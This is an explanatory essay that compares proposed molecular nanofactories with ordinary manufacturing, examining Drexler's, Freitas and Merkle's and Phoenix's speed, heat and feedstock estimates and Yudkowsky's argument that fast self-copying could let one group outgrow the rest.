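# Molecular nanotechnology compared with ordinary manufacturing: speed, raw materials and takeover scenarios

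## What is molecular nanotechnology, and why is it said to differ from a car factory?

Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making products with programmable machines the size of molecules. These machines would join small molecules together, one reaction after another, putting nearly every atom where the design specifies. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has built such a machine. The idea matters outside engineering because some people argue that whoever had these machines first might be able to stop buying from the rest of the world, grow faster than it, and end up in control.

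Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a short version of that argument in 2008, using car manufacturing as the contrast. A car maker depends on thousands of other firms to roll its steel, make the chips for its engine controls and generate its electricity, and those firms have suppliers too. To double the output of cars, many of these firms would have to expand as well. A machine that builds from atoms would get its parts from the environment, which Yudkowsky says holds an unlimited supply of "perfectly machined spare parts". One carbon atom bonds just like another, so no supplier has to cut it to size, and air and water contain carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. If the machine could also make solar cells, it would have its own energy.

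Yudkowsky cared about this independence because a group can only improve what it makes itself. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, who could use his software to write better software but had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company. Improving his tools did not make the chips faster or the power cheaper. When a group makes more of its own inputs, more of its improvements lead to further improvements.

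### The basic terms

In a flask, molecules move about in solution and react when they happen to collide in the right orientation with enough energy. In mechanosynthesis, a device holds a reactive molecule in position and brings it up against the workpiece, so that a bond forms only where the two meet. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler describes guided chemistry, in which machinery brings reactive molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. He rejects the picture, often found in popular accounts, of tiny fingers picking up single atoms ("That's not how chemistry works").

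A nanofactory is a proposed sealed device in which a great many molecular machines work together to make a product large enough to hold. Its feedstock is the material it takes in, which can range from purified chemicals in a tank to raw air, water and rock. A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines, that can copy itself. The doubling time is how long a growing stock of machines takes to double.

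The car comparison depends on the remaining term, closure, which is the share of its own parts that a production system can make without outside suppliers. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of the subject, Robert Freitas and Merkle (2004) split closure into three requirements: the system must be able to shape matter in every way its own construction needs, supply the energy for the work, and control the whole process. A system with 96% closure must get the other 4% of its parts from outside. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it. For large machines, the main vitamin parts are usually microchips.

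Freitas and Merkle also describe a car maker that absorbed most of its supply chain, which makes the contrast with car factories less sharp. In 1918 Henry Ford began building a complex on an 1,100-acre site at River Rouge, outside Detroit. Ore, limestone and lumber came from Ford's own mines, quarries and mills, and coal from his own fields. The plant made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, moved everything on a hundred miles of internal railway, and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in making automobiles.

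But closure in making cars is weaker than closure in making car factories. To multiply, a plant must also build its own presses, lathes and locomotives, and Freitas and Merkle do not claim that the Rouge did. They point out that all the factories of the United States taken together can do this, since those factories came from other factories. The case for nanotechnology is that a system small enough to fit in a box might have the same ability.

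Freitas and Merkle compare two machines to show why size might matter. A chip-making machine weighs several tons and makes about one chip a minute, so by their reckoning it needs some 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. Drexler's design for a molecular arm contains about four million atoms, and at a million atoms placed per second the arm would handle its own weight in about four seconds. The 24-day figure is rough because it assumes chips weighing several ounces, far more than real ones, so the true time would be longer still. A more serious problem is that the chip machine exists while the arm is a design, and the million placements per second are part of its specification. The comparison also covers only the time each machine takes to process its own weight in material, not the time to make a working copy of itself.

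### What the word usually means today

Most of what is now called nanotechnology is not molecular nanotechnology. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, defines the field by size, as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), that definition includes ultrafine powders, coatings and carbon nanotubes, even when ordinary bulk chemistry produces them and no machine positions their atoms. Chip plants also deposit and etch atoms in bulk, although the chips they make are intricate and have tiny parts. A transistor contains tens of thousands of atoms.

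Some laboratory work comes closer. Researchers at IBM spelled the company's name in single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, and chemists design DNA strands that fold themselves into chosen shapes. In a brief investigation of the risks, the foundation Open Philanthropy counted both as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither allows programmable manufacture of objects on a human scale. No nanofactory exists, and scientists disagree on whether one is possible. Drexler, who thinks it is, writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the chain of developments still to come "remains long".

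### From tiny lathes to a desktop factory

People usually trace the idea to a December 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, in which the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) proposed using ordinary tools to build progressively smaller ones. An operator would move a set of levers, and mechanical hands a quarter of normal size would copy the movements. Those hands would build quarter-size tools and another set of hands a quarter of their own size, and so on down to lathes at 1/4,000 of full scale. A billion such lathes would contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe, so Feynman treated the materials as free and imagined "a billion tiny factories" drilling and stamping at once. He also considered a car shrunk 4,000 times, to about a millimetre, and concluded that the graininess of atoms would still cause no trouble.

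At the end of the lecture, Feynman asked what people could do if they could arrange atoms one by one, within the limits of chemical stability. He noted that identical parts are easier to make at this scale, which anticipated half of Yudkowsky's point about spare parts by almost fifty years. Nobody can build two large machines with exactly the same dimensions, but a machine 100 atoms high only has to be accurate to within half of one percent, because its height must be a whole number of atoms.

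The idea that the parts lie all around also has a forerunner. In lectures that began in 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a self-copying machine, directed by a memory tape, in what Freitas and Merkle describe as a "sea" or stockroom of spare parts. Yudkowsky's parts are atoms, whereas von Neumann's were finished components that somebody would have had to make.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, reversed Feynman's approach by proposing to start with the atomically precise machinery in living cells and build upwards. His table matched ordinary machine parts to molecular ones: collagen for cables, the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail for motors, and the ribosome (the cell's protein-making machine) for a production line. Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold predictably, then use them to build machines that could position reactive groups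 of atoms. Protein machines need water and mild temperatures, so their main use would be to build a second generation from stiffer, densely bonded materials that needed neither. Drexler also claimed in passing that production at this scale could run without human workers, so labour costs, including the labour of making more production equipment, would approach zero.

Drexler's popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, gave the idea its best-known form, the replicating assembler. Freitas and Merkle liken an assembler to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and so controls when and where they react. It would build both products and more assemblers. Many readers imagined free-roaming "nanobots" that might eat the world and turn it into "gray goo", which Drexler considers a misreading. In his letter for the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled explaining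 that sensibly designed assemblers would require specially prepared materials. He added that further study had shown the whole approach to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that nobody needs tiny self-replicating machines.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) works from the physics of small moving parts through the chemistry of mechanosynthesis to the design of a complete factory. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, the factory would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product an hour. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the first mechanisms sort and orient them. Conveyor-like mills then join the molecules into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms assemble the blocks into larger pieces, which larger arms assemble in turn. There are ten stages in all, and the machines at each stage are bigger and slower than those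 before.

Drexler used a car to illustrate how few stages it could take to build a large object from molecules. If robots assembled the car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots had assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on down, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from its molecules.

In this design, each arm stays in place and does one job, and no single arm can copy itself. The factory as a whole can still replicate if it can make every component it contains. At a kilogram an hour, making a second factory would take about an hour. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) likewise describes a factory that produces duplicates and larger versions of itself. Sealed factories therefore rule out a swarm of escaped nanobots but still allow the fast growth on which the argument about power depends.

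### The argument as numbered premises

1. Small machines work fast.
2. Their parts and their energy are available everywhere.
3. They can therefore copy themselves quickly, without trade.
4. Whoever has them first could outgrow everyone else.

Premise 1 comes mainly from Drexler, who reasons that a machine's working frequency rises as its size falls. According to Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* claims that each device could perform more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second, and that production systems could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Yudkowsky states Premise 2 explicitly in his 2008 essay. His remark about cars does not mention speed, although he assumes quick copying elsewhere in the essay.

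Premise 3 depends on both of the others. A fast machine that has to buy its parts can grow only as quickly as its suppliers deliver them. A machine that needs no suppliers isn't alarming either if it grows slowly. An oak, for example, builds itself from air, water, soil and sunlight, but takes decades to do so.

How much premise 4 gets out of premise 3 depends on the doubling time. If a stock of machines starts at N0 and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

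N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

A one-kilogram factory that doubles every day would grow to 128 kilograms in a week and about a million tonnes in thirty days. If it doubled every year, it would gain only about 60 grams in those thirty days. If a rival with identical machines started a week later, the leader would stay 128 times as large under daily doubling for as long as both kept growing, but only a little more than 1% larger under yearly doubling. The formula assumes that the doubling time stays fixed, so neither group can run short of material, energy or ways to get rid of heat.

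A small lead in time therefore becomes a large lead in size only if premise 1 is right about the speed. Yudkowsky did not think size alone would decide the outcome, since somebody would still have to design weapons. He could also believe that countries would advance gradually, with none ever pulling far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, doubted more generally that one group could outgrow the rest.

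The numbered list obscures a mismatch between its first two premises. The factory whose speed Drexler estimated takes in a prepared solution rather than raw materials from its surroundings. Notes of a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015) record Drexler saying that *Nanosystems* deliberately dealt with a smaller range of input materials than *Engines of Creation* had. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* names methanol, ammonia and hydrogen as suitable feedstocks, at tens of cents per kilogram. A chemical industry still has to make them, at present largely from petroleum and biomass, so the factory's owner would need some suppliers, though far fewer than a car maker does.

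The machine in premise 2 would also have to refine its own materials from the air and the ground, and the one-hour figure doesn't include that work. Yudkowsky treated refining and self-copying as separate steps. He pictured machines that manufacture 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of themselves and still need one last expensive chip. He also supposed that by the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw surroundings, many others would have machines that could do it from feedstock.

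## Why would smaller machines work faster?

The tip of a short arm travels less distance per swing than the tip of a long one, so if both tips move at the same speed, the short arm makes more motions per minute. The claim that molecular machines would be fast is based on applying this observation to arms ten million times shorter than a factory robot's.

### The scaling law

Take two arms of the same shape and material, one a metre long and the other 100 nanometres, and suppose that each motion covers a distance about equal to the arm's length L. If the tip moves at speed v, then

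time per motion = L / v

motions per second = v / L

At a tip speed of one metre per second, the long arm makes one motion a second and the short arm makes ten million.

The tip speed stays the same because a shorter arm can accelerate harder. A material can take only so much force per unit of area, so the greatest force an arm can exert grows with its cross-section, as L². Its mass grows with its volume, as L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it scales as 1/L, and the short arm can accelerate ten million times as hard. Starting from rest with acceleration a, a tip covers the distance L in a time √(2L/a). Since a scales as 1/L, this time is proportional to L, and the average speed is the same for every size. Union College's teaching page *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems* lists these relations from the second chapter of *Nanosystems*. According to the physics notes *What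 can we learn from scaling*, a fly is hard to hit because such a small body can accelerate much faster than a person can react.

The same reasoning shows how much material an arm can handle. If the arm moves pieces in proportion to its own size, each piece has a mass that goes as L³. The arm moves 1/L of them per second, so its output goes as L². A smaller arm handles less material, but its own mass has fallen by even more:

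time to process its own mass = L³ / L² = L

Suppose the metre-long arm weighs 100 kilograms and moves a one-kilogram piece every second, so that it handles its own mass in 100 seconds. The 100-nanometre arm handles its own mass in a ten-millionth of that time, or ten microseconds, so 100 kilograms of the small arms would handle ten million times as much material per second as the one large arm. Drexler relies on this in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* when he claims that small machines would be productive as well as quick.

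The ten-microsecond figure holds only if the pieces shrink as much as the arm does, but atoms have a fixed size. The metre-long arm moves a hundredth of its own mass with each motion, while Drexler's molecular arm adds roughly one atom, a four-millionth of its mass. The molecular arm needs four seconds to handle its own mass, which is 400,000 times longer than the scaling law alone would give.

A large machine that handles single atoms is far slower. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, says a typical scanning probe microscope weighs two kilograms and performs ten automated operations per second. If each operation placed one carbon atom, the microscope would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to place its own weight. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, assumed that Drexler's arm would be no faster than such a microscope. A commenter,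 Mark Friedenbach, objected that the microscope is slow because of its large piezoelectric parts (crystals that stretch under a voltage), which a molecular arm would not have. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* nevertheless predicts that the first simple assembler will be a large device, so a very slow machine might make the first molecular machine parts.

### Drexler's arm, and why it is so thick

The arm in *Nanosystems* is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with 49 parts. Freitas and Merkle allow about ten million atoms for the arm and a support structure. Adding the support raises the time the machine needs to process its own mass from four seconds to ten.

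The arm has a millionth of a second to complete each cycle, which Drexler described in a popular account from 1991 that Freitas and Merkle quote. The arm presses a loaded tool against the workpiece, and a couple of atoms jump across. The spent tool goes back down a tube inside the arm, and another comes up. Clamps lock the fresh tool in place, and the arm leans over to the next site.

Drexler considers this rate leisurely. In *Engines of Creation* he pointed out that a person can flap an arm several times a second, and that an assembler arm a hundred atoms long would be about fifty million times shorter. A million motions per second would then be like a human arm moving about once a minute. For the longer arm in *Nanosystems*, the equivalent is one human motion every seven or eight seconds, which is still not strenuous.

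The arm could be shorter and faster if it did not have to hold its tip so still. At room temperature every part of it vibrates, and if the tip strays too far, the molecule it carries bonds in the wrong place. For a tip held with stiffness k, the typical displacement is

x = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps x to about 0.02 nanometres, a fifth of the 0.1-nanometre precision that Drexler specifies. But stiffness falls in proportion to L when an arm shrinks, while the atoms it places stay the same size. So Drexler made the arm thick and stubby, and it takes millions of atoms of machinery to hold one or two atoms steady.

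That stiffness makes the arm accurate. For one kind of reaction, in which the arm adds a fragment to the chosen end of a carbon-carbon double bond, Drexler calculated that the error rate could be as low as one in 10¹⁵. At a million operations per second, that would be one mistake in about thirty years of continuous work. His popular account gives a rate of one in a trillion, or one mistake every twelve days at the same speed. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even the lower error rate would leave about 50 billion atoms out of place, though very thinly spread.

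### The copying time in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler's best-known speed estimate is for a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer, reached a total of less than 150 million, and then assumed a billion to be safe. One arm would place a million atoms per second:

1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

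That is about 17 minutes. The arithmetic and the compounding are both right, since 36 doublings in ten hours would give more than 68 billion replicators. The atom count looks reasonable too. A later assembler design by Freitas and Merkle is detailed enough to have a chemical formula, which totals about 204 million atoms, although it could copy itself only in a very specialised environment.

The rate of a million atoms per second is the weak part of the argument, because more detailed designs for simple replicators are much slower. *Nanosystems* describes a design whose actuators step ten million times a second, but moving the arm to the right spot takes so many steps that the machine completes only about 200 operations per second. Freitas and Merkle report that it would need about a day to build something as complex as itself.

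An assembler that Merkle designed in 1999 gives about the same result. Its operators would control it by sending pressure pulses through the surrounding fluid, and at ten million pulses per second it would take 28 hours to assemble a billion atoms. That is 10,000 atoms per second, or a thousand pulses per atom. With the same number of atoms as Drexler's replicator, it would take a hundred times as long to copy itself.

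### How to build something large

A single arm would be far too slow to make anything a person could hold. Phoenix calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that an arm placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Making a kilogram in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms, but at ten million atoms each, the arms together would weigh only about three grams.

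The harder problem is that so many arms cannot all reach the same workpiece. Each arm has to build its own tiny block, and other machines have to join the blocks. In convergent assembly, they join them in stages. Eight blocks make one block twice as wide, eight of those make the next size up, and so on.

One might expect the large machines at the end to be a bottleneck, since they are slow. Freitas and Merkle show why they need not be. Suppose one machine joins eight half-metre blocks into a one-metre product in 100 seconds. The machines that make the half-metre blocks are half the size, so they work twice as fast, and four of them can supply all eight blocks in the same 100 seconds. At each step down there are four times as many machines, working twice as fast, on products with an eighth of the mass:

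4 × 2 × 1/8 = 1

The same mass passes through every stage each second. Since 2³⁰ is about a billion, thirty doublings in size lead from one-nanometre blocks to a one-metre product. If the characteristic time for handling the smallest blocks is 100 nanoseconds and doubles at each stage, the last stage takes about 100 seconds. The first product appears after 200 to 300 seconds, and another follows every 100 seconds. Such a factory would fill about 16 cubic metres and could make its own volume of parts in roughly half an hour.

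The largest stage in this example is easy to achieve, since the material moves at only about a centimetre per second, but the smallest stage can't work as described. Joining eight one-nanometre blocks in 200 nanoseconds means 40 million placements per second, forty times the rate of Drexler's arm. The machine would also be only four nanometres wide, while Drexler's arm is 100 nanometres long. A real factory would have to start by joining larger blocks, and the time needed to make those blocks would then determine its speed.

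In Drexler's factory, mills make those first blocks. A mill carries molecules on a belt past fixed stations, each of which presses two reactants together. No arm has to swing back or change its tool, so mills can be very fast. But each station performs only one operation, and nobody had worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all of its own parts, so Phoenix avoided mills.

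Phoenix instead used small programmable fabricators, modelled loosely on Merkle's assembler. Each builds a cube 200 nanometres wide, containing about 1.4 billion atoms. Nearly all the time goes into making the cubes, since carrying them through nineteen stages of assembly would take only a few seconds. Merkle calculated that the mechanism could run ten times faster without the pressure pulses, which would cut the 28 hours to about three. He also told Phoenix that a hundred times the original frequency should work "if you're careful", which would cut the time to about 15 minutes. Phoenix settled on three hours, which he called "plausible, though not defensible".

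### Comparison with machines that exist

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses kinesin as an example of how fast small machines are. Kinesin is a protein that carries cargo inside cells by walking along fibres, at up to 200 steps per second. That is quick compared with a person's legs, but each step covers only eight nanometres. To move at one metre per second, as in the scaling example, kinesin would have to take 125 million steps per second, about 600,000 times its top rate.

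Ribosomes are a closer match for a molecular arm because they also build things by following instructions. A bacterial ribosome adds around 20 amino acids per second to a growing protein. It weighs about 2.5 million times as much as a hydrogen atom, so it takes roughly 20 minutes to make its own weight in protein. It is also smaller than Drexler's arm, which shows that size alone doesn't determine speed. A ribosome spends much of its time waiting for the right molecule to drift in through the water.

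Some enzymes are far quicker. Drexler cites carbonic anhydrase, which can process almost a million molecules per second, and argues that conveyors would remove the wait for the next molecule. The enzyme shows that chemical reactions can happen this quickly, but it performs the same simple reaction every time, on small molecules that arrive by themselves. Drexler's arm would have to move to a new site and change tools between reactions.

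Fast-growing bacteria can divide about every 20 minutes, so a copying time of 17 minutes for a replicator is not outlandish. Bacteria do this with tens of thousands of slow ribosomes working at once, in a broth that supplies ready-made nutrients. A replicator with enough slow arms could therefore also copy itself quickly.

The arm compares less favourably with an industrial robot than one might expect. A large factory robot weighs about a tonne, lifts up to 200 kilograms and might take ten seconds per cycle, so it can handle its own weight in under a minute.

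| Machine | Does it exist? | Rate of work | Time to process its own mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arm, with supports | No | 1 million atoms per second | 10 seconds |
| Large factory robot | Yes | 200 kg every 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Bacterial ribosome | Yes | 20 amino acids per second | 20 minutes |
| Fast-growing bacterium | Yes | One division every 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| *Nanosystems* factory | No | 1 kg per hour | 1 hour |
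| Phoenix's nanofactory | No | Up to 4 kg every 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Scanning probe microscope | Yes | 10 atoms per second | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

A car plant full of robots does not double every minute, because the robots move parts that other machines have already made. The molecular arm would process its own mass in ten seconds, which is more impressive than the robot moving its own mass in fifty, because the arm would start from molecules. Drexler's whole factory would still take 360 times as long as his arm to process its own mass, because most of the factory consists of walls, computers, cooling channels and large machinery, and the tool tips have to produce all of these.

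Small motors give a more direct test of whether tip speed stays constant, and early ones were much slower than the scaling law predicts. By 1990, engineers had built electrostatic motors with rotors 100 micrometres across, which turned about 250 times per second, according to Freitas and Merkle. An ordinary motor with a rotor a thousand times wider might turn 50 times per second, so by the scaling law the tiny one should turn 50,000 times per second. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working electric car 4.8 millimetres long, a thousandth of full size. It reached ten centimetres per second, or about 21 times its own length per second. A full-size car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about six times its own length per second, so shrinking the car a thousandfold made it less than four times faster by this measure.

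The scaling law gives the speed that a material's strength would allow. These machines do not refute it, but they show how much other effects can reduce that speed. The machines had rough surfaces, and the little car had an electromagnetic motor, a type that works poorly at small sizes.

### Friction, heat and wear

Feynman warned in 1959 that "all things do not simply scale down in proportion", and gave the example of molecular attraction, which makes small parts stick together. Lubrication caused a related problem in the Nippondenso car. The car's moving parts showed wear after about 2,000 seconds of running, but when the engineers added a tenth of a microgram of lubricant to the wheel bearings, the mechanism seized because oil that flows easily in a full-size bearing was too thick for one so small.

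If wear followed the same rules at every scale, a part that lasted a year at ordinary size would last about 30 milliseconds at a billionth of that size, according to a Union College calculation. Union College also cautions that friction between atoms behaves differently, so the figure may mean little. Drexler expects molecular parts not to wear gradually, because a strong bond is either intact or broken. Some micromotors have also lasted well, including a silicon type from the University of Utah that ran for more than 300 million turns.

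Heat is harder to avoid, because when a machine shrinks and its parts keep the same speed, the power it handles per unit of volume rises in inverse proportion to its length. Union College compares a car's gearbox, which transmits about four million watts per cubic metre, with a one-nanometre cube that pushes with a billionth of a newton at one metre per second. The cube would handle 10¹⁸ watts per cubic metre. A cubic centimetre of such machines would handle a terawatt, the output of about a thousand large power stations. If a millionth of that became heat, the block would have to shed a megawatt. *Nanosystems*, in a list that Rintamaki reproduces, puts the possible cooling for a cubic centimetre at about 100,000 watts.

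So the designers slow their machines down. The drag on a sliding part consumes power in proportion to the square of its speed, as Freitas and Merkle note. Halving the speed halves the output but cuts the friction heat to a quarter, so the machine loses half as much energy to friction for each kilogram of product. In Merkle's assembler, the tip moves at an average of about a millimetre per second, a thousandth of the speed in the scaling example.

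Even then, the factory would give off a lot of heat. Phoenix allowed 4,000 zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules) per atom for friction, 1,000 for the chemistry and 1,000 for computing, and rounded the total up to 10,000 to be safe. That is 5 × 10⁸ joules, or 140 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram of diamond. A factory that made four kilograms in three hours would give off about 200 kilowatts, as much as a hundred electric heaters, from a box of about half a cubic metre. Phoenix proposed cooling it with nearly two litres per second of fluid full of tiny ice capsules, and running it more slowly in people's homes.

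At a kilogram per hour, Drexler's mills would give off about 30 watts of heat if they work as calculated, compared with 140 kilowatts for Phoenix's fabricators. Freitas and Merkle give about 10⁵ joules per kilogram for the mills, compared with 4.8 × 10⁷ for an *E. coli* bacterium copying itself. The mills' low figure depends on each step being nearly reversible, so that the machine recovers most of the energy it puts in. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Merkle has noted that essentially all current proposals would waste much more energy.

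### Spoiled parts and the first working factory

Background radiation damages small machinery, so a factory with enough parts is always losing some. Phoenix estimated that about one fabricator in ten million would fail during each three-hour cycle. A full-size factory would then produce around ten billion bad blocks, any of which might jam a later stage. He therefore gave each module 4,930 spare fabricators alongside its 8,192 working ones. He also allowed an extra cycle for making replacement blocks whenever the factory builds another factory. With that cycle included, a factory needs three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours, to duplicate itself.

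The first factory would take longer, because it has to grow from a single fabricator. The finished factory contains about 2⁵⁷ working fabricators, so if their number doubled every three hours, it would be ready in a week. Phoenix estimates 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days, because the growing factory soon also needs spares, computers, walls and joining machinery.

The 40-day figure depends on every design working the first time. Engineers would have to build about 60 machines in sequence, each around twice the size of the last. If they needed a week to test and correct each one, testing would add more than a year. The nanotechnology company Zyvex Labs argues that making huge numbers of arms work in parallel will take at least as much development as the arm itself.

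Phoenix was more optimistic. An earlier writer, Kaehler, had argued that the need to test each new product would prevent a sudden jump in what people could make. Phoenix replied that if a new version takes hours to build, engineers can debug it almost as programmers debug software. Phoenix seems right that trying again would be quick, but programmers can usually look inside a program that has failed. Phoenix's factory has few sensors and cannot repair itself, and its fabricators are too small to inspect in detail with an ordinary microscope. Engineers could therefore build a new prototype within hours without knowing why the last one jammed.

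## Could atoms from the surroundings replace a supply chain?

A nanofactory that turned out a new prototype every few hours would stop as soon as its feedstock ran out. Yudkowsky's remark about spare parts implies that it need never run out, because it could use whatever was around it. The forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes his later and stronger version of the idea, in which bacteria-sized machines copy themselves using "solar power and atmospheric CHON", meaning carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air.

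### What is right about the claim

Two atoms of the same isotope (the same element with the same number of neutrons) are exactly alike, and a stable atom never wears out. A carbon atom from an old tyre therefore works as well as one from a new diamond. About one carbon atom in ninety is a different isotope, carbon-13, which is 8% heavier than the usual carbon-12 but forms the same bonds, so a builder could normally ignore the difference.

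A car gear takes many more steps to make. Miners dig the ore and coal, a furnace turns them into steel, a mill rolls the steel, and a cutting machine shapes the teeth. Other firms made the cutting machine and hardened its tools. If the gear comes out slightly too wide, the manufacturer has to scrap it.

The iron atoms in a gear are just as perfect as the carbon atoms in the air, and the car industry also gets its atoms from the ground. Its suppliers are paid to arrange them, turning ore into iron or sand into working chips. A molecular factory would have to do all this arranging itself. Any independence it had would come from doing many kinds of processing with one set of machines, rather than from access to atoms, which Ford also had.

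In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed a machine that would copy itself using raw materials from its surroundings, without molecular machinery. Freitas and Merkle reprint his description of this "artificial living plant", which would stand on the seashore and run on solar power. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, sodium and sulphur from the seawater, and silicon from the beach, perhaps with some aluminium and iron. It would make these into wires, gears, screws and pipes, and then into another machine like itself. Moore calculated that if each copy took a year, there would be more than a billion machines after 30 years. The machine would have needed to combine a refinery, a wire works and a machine shop, and nobody has built it.

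### Atoms come already bonded

Loose atoms are rare in nature. Each carbon atom in carbon dioxide is bonded to two oxygen atoms, and each silicon atom in sand is bonded to four. Before a machine can build with the carbon or silicon, it has to capture the right material, keep out contaminants, break the bonds and get rid of the atoms it doesn't need. Extracting one kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide leaves 2.7 kilograms of oxygen.

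A common element isn't necessarily easy to use. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but its atoms are joined in pairs by a very strong triple bond. Plants cannot break that bond, so they depend on bacteria or fertiliser for their nitrogen. Fertiliser factories break it with an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure.

The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed would avoid most of this work. In their design, it floats in liquid octane with acetylene dissolved in it. A carbon tube 0.7 nanometres wide, set into a diamond drawer, holds up to four acetylene molecules. The drawer slides through a tightly sealed hole in the wall, and a rod pushes a molecule into a chamber, where a reactive tool bonds to it. The machine can then carry the molecule wherever it needs carbon.

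This arrangement suits a liquid that is almost entirely octane and acetylene. Seawater contains salts, dissolved gases and the remains of living things, many of them small enough to enter such a tube. The tools inside the machine react with almost anything they touch, so one wrong molecule could ruin a tool. A machine that took in seawater would therefore need filters and sorting stages in front of the tube, plus some way to clean them.

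### Can a few elements do the work of many?

A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay correctly objected that one cannot bond any atom to any other and get something useful. Helium hardly bonds to anything, hydrogen normally forms a single bond, and many arrangements drawn on paper would fall apart or react with their neighbours.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler pointed out that he had written in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". But a factory needs only enough good structures to do its own jobs, and carbon alone can form many of them. Diamond is hard and an electrical insulator, while carbon nanotubes can act as metals or semiconductors, depending on how the sheet of atoms is rolled.

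Computer chips look like a harder case, because Intel's newest processor in 2015 used about a third of all non-radioactive elements. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that manufacturers often choose these elements to suit present production methods. Some keep neighbouring materials from mixing when the chip gets hot during manufacture, and others make solder melt at a lower temperature. A machine that placed atoms where they belonged would not need elements for either purpose. He expected that chips could be made with nanotubes or copper as conductors, silicon or diamond as semiconductors, and a suitable insulator.

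The best worked example is much simpler than a chip. *A Proposed Metabolism for a Hydrocarbon Assembler* (Merkle, 1997) proposes giving up generality for an assembler that makes only stiff hydrocarbons, which contain just carbon and hydrogen. A later design by Freitas and Merkle follows this approach. By their count, it has 195,231,007 carbon atoms, 8,677,806 hydrogen atoms, and 30 atoms each of silicon and tin, which are in the tool tips.

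So the reply to the commenter holds for frames, gears and housings, and it may hold for electronics. Strong magnets usually contain the metal neodymium, but very small motors can run on electrostatic forces instead of magnets. Substitution fails when a product depends on the nucleus of an atom. No arrangement of carbon can replace the uranium in a bomb or a reactor, so a group that wanted either would still have to find uranium.

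### Purified chemicals, bulk materials and raw surroundings

How much a machine must do before it can start building depends on its feedstock. Nearly all the detailed designs start from purified chemicals. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006), the feedstock is acetylene or propane, piped into the home like water and natural gas. Freitas gives wholesale prices of about 17 cents a kilogram for methane and 31 cents for propane. At these prices, an owner would have little reason to make feedstock from air unless somebody cut off the supply.

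Processed bulk materials such as tyres, asphalt, textiles and plastics are less convenient. They are rich in carbon and already gathered in one place, but they consist of long, tangled molecules with various additives. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) argued that the simplest dangerous replicator might consume tyre rubber and road tar, because both are rich in energy and similar enough everywhere that the machine would need only one way to break them down. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt.

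A machine that takes its atoms from raw surroundings needs the most equipment. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of five abilities that a free-roaming replicator would need: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and computer, turning "random chemicals into simple feedstock", and building from that feedstock. The Center calls the fourth ability metabolism. A nanofactory running on piped gas doesn't need it, because a chemical company has already made the feedstock.

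A factory that stayed in one place could do without the shell and the mobility, and a separate unit could handle its metabolism. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that a chemical processor could extract the needed elements from local materials and supply them, dissolved in water, to the nanofactory, so even people in regions without industry could run the factory. He added that the processor would need a lot of energy.

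Freitas thought it would be easy to make the whole system tiny. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, he imagined a hobbyist who makes acetylene from carbon dioxide and water and feeds it to a nanofactory. He called shrinking the acetylene equipment to microscopic size "fairly trivial", and suggested that authorities might ban even the full-size version because somebody could turn it into a replicator fed by air. The Center, by contrast, thought that combining the five abilities would take "substantial engineering and integration".

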